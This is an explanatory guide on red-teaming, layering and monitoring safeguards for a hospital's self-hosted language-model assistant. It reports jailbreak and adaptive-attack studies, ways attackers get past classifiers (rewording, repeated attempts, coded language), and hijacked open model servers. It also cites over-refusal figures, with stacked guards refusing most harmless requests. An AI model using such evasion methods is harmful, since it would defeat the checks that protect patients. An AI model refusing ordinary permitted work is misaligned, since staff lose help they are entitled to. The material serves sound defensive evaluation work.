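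Errors in deciding what counts as an answer can matter as much as the size of the test. An AI judge can label thousands of responses, but in Karne's study it labelled many responses as evasive that people considered harmful, so it undercounted the requests that Gemma answered. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct an overall rate using a smaller set of responses that people have also labelled. Suppose the judge says that the model answered 10% of requests. In the sample that people checked, it recognised 70% of the harmful answers and wrongly marked 1% of the other responses as harmful. The corrected rate is:

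(0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13

The model therefore answered about 78 of the 600 requests, not 60. The interval around the corrected rate should allow for uncertainty in both the test and the smaller sample. A report should also state whether its rates are corrected and which sources of uncertainty its intervals cover, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends.

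The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect, for many common measures of agreement.

The correction gives the hospital a better total but can't identify the 18 extra requests, and counting joint misses requires knowing which requests the model answered. People should therefore read the model's responses to every request that the input classifier did not block. This test has 158 such requests, including the 38 that the classifier sent for review. With eight responses to each, that is 1,264 responses, or about three days' work for one person reading one a minute.

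## Testing the assembled stack before launch

In the test of 600 harmful requests, 12 harmful answers, or 2%, got past every layer of the hospital's stack. But nobody reworded a request after a refusal, which is the first thing a determined user would do. Before launch, the hospital needs to have people attack the assistant in the exact configuration it will run in, and to decide before that test which results would stop the launch.

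### Why separate results do not predict the whole

Layers run in sequence, so each one handles only what the earlier ones let through. Suppose the team tests the output classifier on answers to plainly worded harmful requests. In daily use, the input classifier blocks most of those requests, and the model refuses most of the rest. The harmful answers that reach the output classifier come mainly from requests that got past both layers, and its recall on these answers may be lower than in the test.

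Some layers change the text that the next layer receives. If a layer removed patients' names and record numbers, for example, the model might refuse a harmless question that no longer made sense.

When a layer of the hospital's safeguards blocks a request, a determined user can change the request and try again without knowing which layer stopped it. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research in which attackers defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards one stage at a time.

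### Seven safeguards, separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and repeated most of the work with Llama-2-7B, from the same year. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes, two statistical text filters and a safety reminder in the system prompt. They tested each safeguard against an automated attacker, which they gave 100 harmful goals and information about which safeguard was in place. They ran every attack three times with different random choices.

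The first analysis tested whether the same aims succeeded against different safeguards. This is separate from whether two layers miss the same request. Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like good evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

As a control, the researchers ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, largely because some aims were easier to achieve than others. The correlation for the most similar pair of safeguards was only 0.026 higher than this average, while the control's three correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The researchers therefore could not distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards from that between two attacks on the unprotected model.

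The safeguards are still not independent, since 0.62 is well above zero. But a hospital that attacks two guardrails separately and finds a correlation of 0.6 should repeat the attack without either guardrail before concluding that the two products share a weakness.

The researchers also attacked combinations of safeguards. The last column below shows the refusal rate for 100 harmless requests. These requests were written to resemble the harmful ones, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary traffic.

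| Safeguards around Vicuna | Harmful aims achieved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six guardrails reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 3% to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than tripled the false refusals.

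Testing each safeguard separately would not have predicted the 83% refusal rate. When tested alone, the safeguards between them refused 60% of the harmless requests. The assembled stack refused all of those and another 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to an interaction between two safeguards that change how the model produces its answer. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

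Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how many attacks would succeed. Of the 100 aims, 47% succeeded against all six weaker safeguards when each was tested alone, but 57% succeeded against the six together. The researchers again attribute the difference to interactions between safeguards. Chance may explain part of it, because an attack that works in one run can fail in the next. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of aims, even with no safeguard to stop them. Requiring success in six separate runs would lower the figure further. Whatever the cause, a hospital that combined its results this way would expect more protection than it had.

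The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. A second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, achieved 19% of its aims with the guard model in place and 22% against the unprotected model, so the guard made little measurable difference. The safety reminder had been useless against the first attack but cut the second's success rate from 22% to 7%. A hospital that tested with only one kind of attack could easily have kept the wrong safeguard.

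These are small, old models, and the attacks used single messages, so the rates are weak evidence about a current system. The problem with combining separate results applies more broadly. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute described an approach that tests safeguards separately and then combines the results, because testing everything at once is often difficult. Separate testing may be unavoidable for measures such as banning accounts, which take effect over weeks. The hospital runs both classifiers and the model on its own servers, so it can test them together.

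### What ten attempts change

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measures how much protection remains when an attacker can try again. The study used 300 harmful aims and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test, each aim had one prepared request. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker made up to ten attempts at each aim and stopped at the first success.

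Before the model answers, the layered defence marks the user's text as data that the model should not take instructions from, and adds a safety reminder. The same model then rereads its answer without seeing the conversation and withholds it if it seems harmful. The false-refusal figures below come from 250 safe questions written to look dangerous.

| Model and defence | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, ten attempts | False refusals |
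|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, marking only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, reminder only | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, marking only | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, but a buyer who saw only its 9.7% rate on Qwen would be badly misled. The fixed test could also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. On Llama, the reminder and the marking looked equally good in that test, but when the attacker could try again, the marking failed about twice as often as the reminder.

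A deployer can't calculate the adaptive figure from the fixed one. If every aim had a 9.7% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The measured figure was 45.0%, probably because some aims are much harder to achieve than others.

Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 aims, an attacker that never saw the replies defeated the layered defence on 41, and one that read them defeated it on 48, a difference that could be chance. Making refusal messages vaguer would therefore do little, and limiting how many blocked requests an account can make would probably help more.

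The output check accounted for most of the layered defence's advantage over a single input defence. In the fixed test on Qwen, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time with marked text alone, 18.3% with the reminder added, and 9.7% with the output check added as well. The check also caused only a minority of the false refusals, 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. These results suggest that the hospital should try an output check before it adds instructions to every question, although Bayoumi and colleagues did not test the check by itself.

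The check depended on how well the model judged its own answers, which may be why the defence held up much better on Llama. The hospital uses a separate guard model for this check, so it has to measure the benefit itself.

An earlier version of the defence protected only the requests that a classifier had marked as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. If the hospital likewise sends only flagged questions to gpt-oss-safeguard, its testers should concentrate on harmful requests that the first guard passes.

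### What to settle before the test

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must achieve and finish by deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. A deployer should do the same and, before it has any results, should write down how much leakage it will accept. Otherwise a team that has spent six months on an assistant will be tempted to accept whatever leaked.

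A pre-launch test of the full stack needs one limit for harmful answers and another for false refusals, because an assistant that refuses everything would meet the first limit. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. If a hospital's assistant received 100,000 questions a day, all similar to those harmless ones, Llama Guard would block about 5,100 more of them than ShieldGemma.

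False refusals can be hard to trace once a system is running. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the service refused standard exam questions in anatomy and pharmacology, and that evaluators could not determine why from outside. The hospital can trace refusals in its own system if each layer writes a distinct code to the log.

People who did not build the stack should test it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this separation because a team that attacks protections it designed may overlook the same weakness twice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. The hospital could show its testers the classifier's policy, because a dishonest pharmacist might well have read it.

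A leak rate means little unless the hospital knows how much effort testers spent, so it also has to set a limit on that effort and should record how long each success took. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) plots the time each tester spends against the number of harmful requests they get the assistant to fulfil. A weakness that a clerk finds in two minutes is a much bigger problem for a hospital than one that takes a specialist all afternoon.

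Automated attacks can supplement the human ones with a modest amount of computing. Bayoumi and colleagues used one consumer graphics card and needed about four minutes per attack goal, or 165 hours for all eight adaptive runs. A larger model would need more computing.

The team should judge the stack by how many harmful answers it produces, rather than how many requests it blocks. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 attack requests on Llama-2, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway. Their AI judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge found 167 of those harmful. Treating the ungraded answers as safe would have hidden many successful attacks.

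Finally, someone has to accept the risk that remains. In England, the DCB0160 standard sets clinical risk management requirements for care organisations that deploy health IT, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. At RDaSH, an NHS trust, the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorises each deployment and accepts any remaining clinical risk for the organisation. The hospital group gives this role to its chief executive, because its head of digital services selected the model and would otherwise be judging their own choice.

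### The hospital's launch decision

The hospital records its plan before testing starts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | The exact versions of the model, classifiers, policy, thresholds and system prompt that staff will use |
| Testers | Two pharmacists and a nurse from another hospital, and two outside security specialists |
| Harmful aims | 20 each on stealing medicines, looking up colleagues' records and harming a patient |
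| Budget for each aim | 20 attempts or 45 minutes, whichever ends first |
| Stopping rule | End work on an aim at the first harmful answer; after three failed rounds, cancel the launch and reconsider the design |
| Harmless questions | 3,000 ordinary ones from staff, and 500 clinical ones about overdoses, opioids or self-harm |
| Retesting | The whole test again after a change to the model, a classifier, the policy, a threshold, the system prompt or the kinds of input allowed |
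| Person who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive |

Each round takes up to 45 hours of testers' time. The limits vary with the harm. The hospital tolerates some leaks about stealing medicines because it also has locked cabinets and drug counts, but it has no comparable protection against someone who wants to harm a patient.

| Measure | Limit | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
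| Aims achieved: harming a patient | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aims achieved: stealing medicines | 2 of 20 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Aims achieved: colleagues' records | 2 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary questions refused | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 48 | 57 | 51 |
| Clinical questions refused | 25 of 500 (5%) | 21 | 36 | 24 |

After the first round, the team lowers the input classifier's threshold. That brings the leaks within the limits, but the assistant now refuses 7.2% of the clinical questions. The team restores the old threshold and rewrites parts of the policy. In the third round, the stack meets every limit.

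The testers use new aims and questions in each round because the team could otherwise adjust the stack to the old ones without improving it. A stack is still more likely to pass by luck if it gets several chances, so the plan allows only three rounds.

The chief executive should know that the stack passed only narrowly. With no successes in 20 aims, a true success rate of up to 14% is plausible. The refusal rate for clinical questions was 4.8%, but its 95% interval runs from 3.2% to 7.0%, so the true rate may be over the limit. The hospital could run a larger test or require the whole interval to fall below the limit, but that requirement would be much harder to meet.

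In this example, the chief executive approves the launch for typed questions from clinical staff only. The signed decision lists the four aims that testers still achieved, explains why the hospital accepts that risk, requires drug counts to continue on every ward, and names the person who can switch the assistant off.

The approval covers only this configuration. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major configuration. If the poisons unit asked for a looser threshold, its version of the assistant would need its own test.

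Replacing the model would also require a new test, and resending the requests that had worked before would not be enough. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had defeated a protected Qwen and tried each one once on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. A new model at the hospital might likewise refuse nearly all the old requests, even if testers could defeat it with new ones as often as they had defeated the old model.

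## Reducing the failures the layers share

In the hospital's test of 600 harmful requests, 35 got past both the input classifier and the model, about twice as many as if the two layers had failed independently. The hospital could lower that number with a more accurate classifier or with one that misses different requests from the model. To find the second kind, it needs to know what its present layers have in common.

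### Searching for shared causes

Nuclear engineers group components that have a high potential for common-cause failure. According to the NRC, grouped components are usually similar in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Engineers call these similarities coupling factors. If the same crew services two pumps of the same design, a mistake that disables one may well disable the other.

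The hospital can search its own stack the same way. Suppose it runs gpt-oss-120b as the assistant and uses gpt-oss-safeguard for both classifiers. A program called a gateway passes text from one layer to the next.

| Coupling factor | Shared cause to look for | What the hospital finds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Base model and training data | OpenAI made the guard by fine-tuning gpt-oss | Compare the guard's misses with those of a guard that has another base |
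| Function | Written policy | Both classifiers apply one policy, which omits falsified drug counts | Ask people who did not write the policy to look for gaps |
| Installation | Gateway | If a classifier does not reply in two seconds, the gateway lets the text through | Stop each classifier on the test copy and see what reaches the user |
| Maintenance | Supplier and updates | The IT department updates the software for all three layers on the same night | Update one layer at a time and repeat a short test |
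| Environment | Input channel | The chat page cuts off long notes before any layer receives them | Test with long notes as well as short questions |

The gateway is the most urgent problem, because both classifiers could go offline on a busy night without anyone noticing. The hospital can set the gateway to withhold answers when a classifier doesn't respond. The assistant will then sometimes be unavailable, so wards need to keep the printed formulary within reach.

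Guards from different suppliers can share a base model. *TRACE* (2026), a safety evaluation benchmark, lists the base of each guard it tested, and both NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and the larger version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 come from Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma have different bases, but the makers of both used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements about AI answers. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can also share design choices and evaluation methods, which makes one model a less independent check on another.

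A search like this can still miss an important cause. The four text guards that Karne tested have four different base models, yet all of them did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, apparently because they treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. A list of suppliers and components would not have revealed this. The hospital can use the list to decide where to test, but it has to run the tests to find out how many misses the layers share.

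### Three ways to make layers differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to making protections fail at different times.

Designers use separation so that whatever causes one protection to fail is less likely to affect the others. The hospital could run its classifiers on separate servers under separate administrators, and have different people write the input and output policies without consulting each other. At best, the layers would then fail independently, but this is unlikely while they all receive the same requests.

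Forced diversity means building the protections differently, so that what they share affects them differently. The hospital could add a fixed rule that blocks any answer containing a patient number, or replace one classifier with WildGuard, which is built on a Mistral model. For example, Yang's pairing of rules with an AI judge shared about as few misses as unrelated layers would. In theory, forced diversity could even produce layers that never miss the same request.

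Tailored diversity requires more knowledge, because the designer has to find out what gets past one layer and choose another that is especially good at catching it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of hardware units that are most reliable at different temperatures. Guardrails differ similarly in how well they handle long texts. *LongGuard* (2026) compared 15 guardrails on long inputs and found that performance collapsed for WildGuard and ShieldGemma but held up for gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard. A hospital that used WildGuard to check typed questions could therefore use gpt-oss-safeguard to check discharge letters, which are longer.

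A deployer can also train a second model to predict when a guard's verdict is wrong. Faulkner and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three guards, because the guards made different mistakes on the same inputs. A hospital that did this would have to retrain the second model whenever it replaced the guard.

### Buying the second guard from another supplier

Buying a guard from another company is the simplest kind of forced diversity, but research on language models suggests it helps less than a buyer might expect.

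*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. The 60% figure doesn't apply to guards that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", because two such guards always agree when both are wrong. The result for accurate models is more of a concern, since a careful buyer will shortlist the most accurate guards.

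Models also make correlated errors in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

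Using many suppliers does not eliminate shared failures either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the gap is another reason for the hospital to count what gets past all its layers combined.

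Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran the study closest to a guard's task, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true, a yes-or-no decision like a guard's. They used two kinds of probe to read each verdict from the model's internal activity.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
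| False statements both models accepted, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False statements both models accepted, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both were wrong. One reason is that correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. Another is that two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, both models in a pair were wrong 8.4% of the time on the second probe, whether they came from the same family or different ones. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the families differed.

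To see how this could affect a purchase, suppose the hospital's model misses 10% of harmful requests and Gorbett and colleagues' first pair of correlations applies to guards. All three candidates below have the same false-positive rate.

| Candidate guard | Miss rate | Correlation with the model's misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the model | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
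| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

A guard from a different model family is worth choosing if it is as accurate as the others, but not if it misses twice as many harmful requests. The hospital should therefore test each candidate on harmful requests that the current guard passes and the model answers, holding the stack's total false-positive rate constant, and buy the one that catches the most. If two candidates do about equally well, the one with a different base model is the safer choice, because it is less likely to share a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

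Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false statements that both models had accepted. Given one of these statements and a true one that the models had also accepted, it identified the false one about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy fell to 64% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that the researchers trained only to tell true statements from false ones did better than the detector on familiar data. These results suggest that a layer designed around known mistakes may do little against new ones, and that a generally more accurate layer may catch more of both.

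### Retraining a guard on several wordings

Karne tried to remove a shared weakness by training Qwen3Guard to rely less on how bluntly a request states its aim. Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests when they were phrased indirectly, and Qwen3Guard caught 24% of those before the training.

Karne trained several versions of the guard and set each one's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat requests. The fourth column of the table below gives false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

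| Training examples | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, alarming words | Average recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
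| The same, plus hard harmless examples | 91% | About 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus matched examples and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on three wordings of each harmful request raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Every reworded request in its training data was harmful, so it had learned to associate indirect wording with harm. When Karne also included three wordings of harmless requests, those false alarms fell to 1.1% and recall was still 89%. Loosening the original guard's threshold could not have achieved this, because its recall was only 68% even when it flagged 10% of ordinary requests.

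The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless requests that contain alarming words. The usual remedy is to add hard examples, meaning harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a public benchmark. These false alarms barely changed, and average recall on the other benchmarks fell from 55% back to its original 44%. On requests that use persuasion, recall fell from 36% to under 4%.

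Karne argues that the guard learned to pass requests written in the style of the OR-Bench examples, whatever their aim. Those examples are labelled "safe" but are indirect and touch on harmful subjects, as are many persuasive harmful requests. The effect was worse in a guard that had never been trained on the three wordings, with recall dropping to 4% on the requests Gemma answered.

The last version in the table used harmless requests with alarming words, again in three wordings, and a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless text. This halved the false positives on alarming words but lowered recall on persuasive requests by 13 points.

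False flags would affect a hospital more than most services, because nurses routinely use alarming words. If 5,000 of its 100,000 daily questions were like those in XSTest, the original guard would wrongly flag about 20 of them. The version with 89% recall would flag about 470, and the last version about 240. The rate of false flags also depends on the guard. When Karne repeated the work on Llama Guard 3, recall rose from 5% to 90%, but the equivalent of the last version flagged 13.3% of the XSTest questions.

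The 98% and 89% are probably optimistic for other settings, because the same AI model wrote the rewordings for both training and testing. The smaller gains on the 24 other benchmarks are a better guide to how the method would perform on requests from elsewhere. The method still suits a deployer with its own data. The hospital could collect harmful and harmless requests about opioids, rewrite both at several levels of directness and train on all of them. It would then become the modifier of its guard, and its launch plan would require it to test the whole stack again.

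### Choosing layers for different failure conditions

A retrained guard still has to recognise a harmful request to stop it, as does every other classifier in the stack. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that safety researchers should look closely at such shared conditions. They want research to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over techniques that are less likely to fail, because techniques that fail together add little protection.

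One paper compares seven ways of making AI systems safe, mostly through training, against seven conditions in which each might fail. It tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable differences. The comparison leaves out monitoring, which the paper describes as promising for layered protection because it is so different from training.

Their method applies to guardrails better than their preference for difference over reliability does. They are concerned with catastrophes from future systems, for which nobody can run 600 test cases and count the shared failures. The hospital can run such tests, and the candidate guards above show that a different but less accurate layer can leave it worse off.

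One of their seven conditions applies to the hospital almost unchanged. They call the burden of making a system safe a "safety tax", and point out that a technique fails if people will not accept it. For the hospital, the tax is mostly blocked questions. If ward staff complain, managers may loosen both classifiers in the same week, and then having different suppliers makes no difference. The launch plan requires a full retest after any change of threshold, which makes it harder to loosen them on impulse.

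### Limits that do not depend on recognising harm

*UniGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, warns against treating the model as a complete safety solution in healthcare or in systems that use tools. It recommends adding human oversight, a way to appeal, and limits elsewhere in the system.

A limit on what a system can do works even when nothing in the system recognises the danger. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) tested this with simulated cars. Its guard sits between the driving model and the controls and restricts throttle, brake and steering. If radar detects an obstacle, the guard can stop the car even though the model has not identified the object. In unusual situations, the guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. It also left some cars stationary until time ran out, because it cannot find a safe route after blocking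 a dangerous command.

The hospital could apply similar limits if it connected the assistant to its record and ordering systems.

| Measure | What it prevents even if every classifier misses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No access to staff medical records | The assistant revealing a colleague's record | Advice on getting the record some other way |
| Permission to draft orders but not send them | An order that nobody has approved | A person approving a bad order |
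| Maximum doses in the pharmacy system | An order above the maximum | A wrong dose below it, or a wrong weight in the record |
| A daily limit on failed requests | A long series of attempts by one account | A harmful request that succeeds early |

Removing access, where possible, is the strongest of these measures because no prompt can make the assistant reveal a record it cannot open. It is also the least disruptive if staff never needed the function. The dose limit could catch the assistant's error with children's doses, which neither classifier flagged, if the order went through the pharmacy system. These measures do little about harmful advice, so an assistant that mainly writes text still needs the classifiers.

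Human approval relies on a person to recognise harm. That can be an advantage, since people recognised most of the implied harm in Karne and Balaji's robot instructions, while three guards flagged almost none. But if the assistant drafted 600 orders a day and a pharmacist spent one minute on each, approval would take ten hours. Under that pressure, pharmacists might approve orders without reading them, so the hospital should reserve approval for actions that could do serious damage.

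A limit on failed requests only needs to count the attempts that the layers blocked. If each attempt at a harmful request has a 1% chance of success, stopping an account after five attempts instead of 20 cuts the chance of at least one success from 18% to about 5%. But if a nurse in a poisons unit asks 40 questions a shift and the layers wrongly block 5% of them, a limit of five would lock that nurse out on about one shift in 20. In that unit, the fifth block should prompt a call from a reviewer instead of a lockout.

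These limits, like the classifiers, need to be checked for shared causes of failure. If the gateway enforced all of them, a single fault or a hostile administrator could disable them along with the classifiers. The hospital should therefore enforce access rights in the record system and maximum doses in the pharmacy system, where they will still work if the gateway fails.

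## Monitoring after launch and repairing failures

The developer of the hospital's model never receives the hospital's traffic, so it cannot notice when a clerk asks how to hide missing opioids, and it cannot suspend the clerk's account. Microsoft told Vicens (2026) that it monitors for emerging misuse of open models, but such monitoring detects only misuse that becomes visible outside the organisation running the model. The hospital therefore has to find and repair its own failures.

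### Servers that nobody watches

Researchers can study neglected deployments from outside because many people leave their model servers open to the internet. Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but it doesn't require a password, so changing one setting can let anyone use it.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for open Ollama servers every day for a year. They found 152,137 internet addresses in total and 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026, 53% more than on the first. About a quarter appeared on only one day, but a tenth appeared on 90 days or more. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, and at least 201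 ran standard instructions that removed safety rules. The researchers could not tell what type of network nearly a fifth of the hosts were on, which makes it hard to find anyone to warn.

These are counts of addresses, and one server can have several over a year. The scans also miss servers behind firewalls, so they don't show what share of self-hosted models is exposed. The problem seems to be growing beyond Ollama. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found a 63% increase in AI-related infrastructure open to the internet in nine months.

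On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 read the lists of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access in 4,209 of them (55%). *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that some of these traces dated from June, so they had been visible for five months. The traces show that someone had added a model, but not that they had stolen anything.

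*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes one intruder in detail. On 12 June 2026, someone connected an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server and let the server's model direct the tool for about eight and a half hours. The tool returned two days later. All its targets were private systems used for practice. Clark's team at the security company Sysdig captured the tool's instructions because it could monitor the server, whereas an ordinary owner would have seen only an open port and a busier machine.

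The hospital can rule out this kind of exposure by checking that nobody outside its network can reach the model server and that ward computers can reach the model only through the gateway. A request that goes straight to the model bypasses the log and both classifiers.

### What to log and who can read it

There is little settled guidance on monitoring, so the hospital has to design much of its own system. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported repeated calls for advice on methods.

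The log should hold each exchange, the classifiers' verdicts, every layer's score, and the version of every component. Staff paste patient details into their questions, which makes the log a likely target for theft. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that run models for customers. Self-hosting avoids that risk, but the hospital's own log and the gateway, which handles every question, then need the same protection as its patient records. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) documents attacks in which intruders exploited AI gateways and harvested credentials.

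One solution is to keep two records. The first contains verdicts, versions, times and coded account numbers but no text, and the hospital can keep it for years. The second contains the text. Only reviewers can open it, and the hospital deletes it sooner. But if the hospital deletes text after 30 days and a reviewer finds a leak that began 60 days ago, nobody can find the earliest cases or the patients they affected.

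Hiding names from reviewers protects patients but can hide misuse. A reviewer who cannot see whose record a clerk asked about won't realise that it belonged to the clerk's colleague. The hospital could hide names by default and let a reviewer uncover one with a second person's approval.

### Alerts, patterns and reports from staff

Live alerts work best for failures that a computer can count:

- a classifier stops responding, or blocks far fewer requests than usual
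- the model writes more answers than the output classifier checks
- a standard harmful test request, which the system sends itself every hour, gets through
- the model server is much busier than the log can explain

The second alert only requires comparing two totals each day. If the model generated 100,000 answers and the output classifier recorded 97,000 verdicts, 3,000 answers went unchecked. The fourth alert might have exposed the intruder Clark describes.

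Some misuse is visible only across several requests. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, an AI system for mental-health support. One user explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger.

Each week, the hospital can count each account's questions on sensitive subjects and compare the count with those of people in the same job. Twenty questions a month about opioid stocks would be normal for a pharmacist but unusual for a porter. If a count is unusual, the hospital should talk to the person before suspending the account, because a porter, for example, may be helping with an audit.

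Staff should also have a button for reporting bad answers. Nurses will probably report blocked questions, and a pharmacist may spot a wrong dose that no classifier would. But few reports do not mean few failures, because a thief who gets a useful answer won't report it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. These estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which are incomplete partly because some users do not report content they were looking for.

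### Why reviewers must read unflagged requests

If the hospital's reviewers read all of the roughly 1,000 requests that the input classifier flags each day, they would learn how many flags were wrong but would never see the harmful requests it missed. If the classifier's recall fell from 80% to 40%, they would notice only that fewer flags were correct, which could also mean that fewer people were misusing the assistant.

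Stamatis and colleagues looked for such misses in 20,000 real conversations with Ash. They ran an AI judge over all of them, and clinicians read the 344 that the judge had flagged but the live classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 80, all of which would have been missed by reviewing only the classifier's flags. The assistant itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, but the other three people got none.

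The judge could have missed cases too, so clinicians who didn't know its verdicts also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six contained signs of risk. The judge had flagged all six, and the assistant had offered resources in each. This is encouraging, but with no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000. The company that makes Ash employs four of the study's six researchers, which is another reason for hospitals to do their own sampling.

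### How long a leak can go unnoticed

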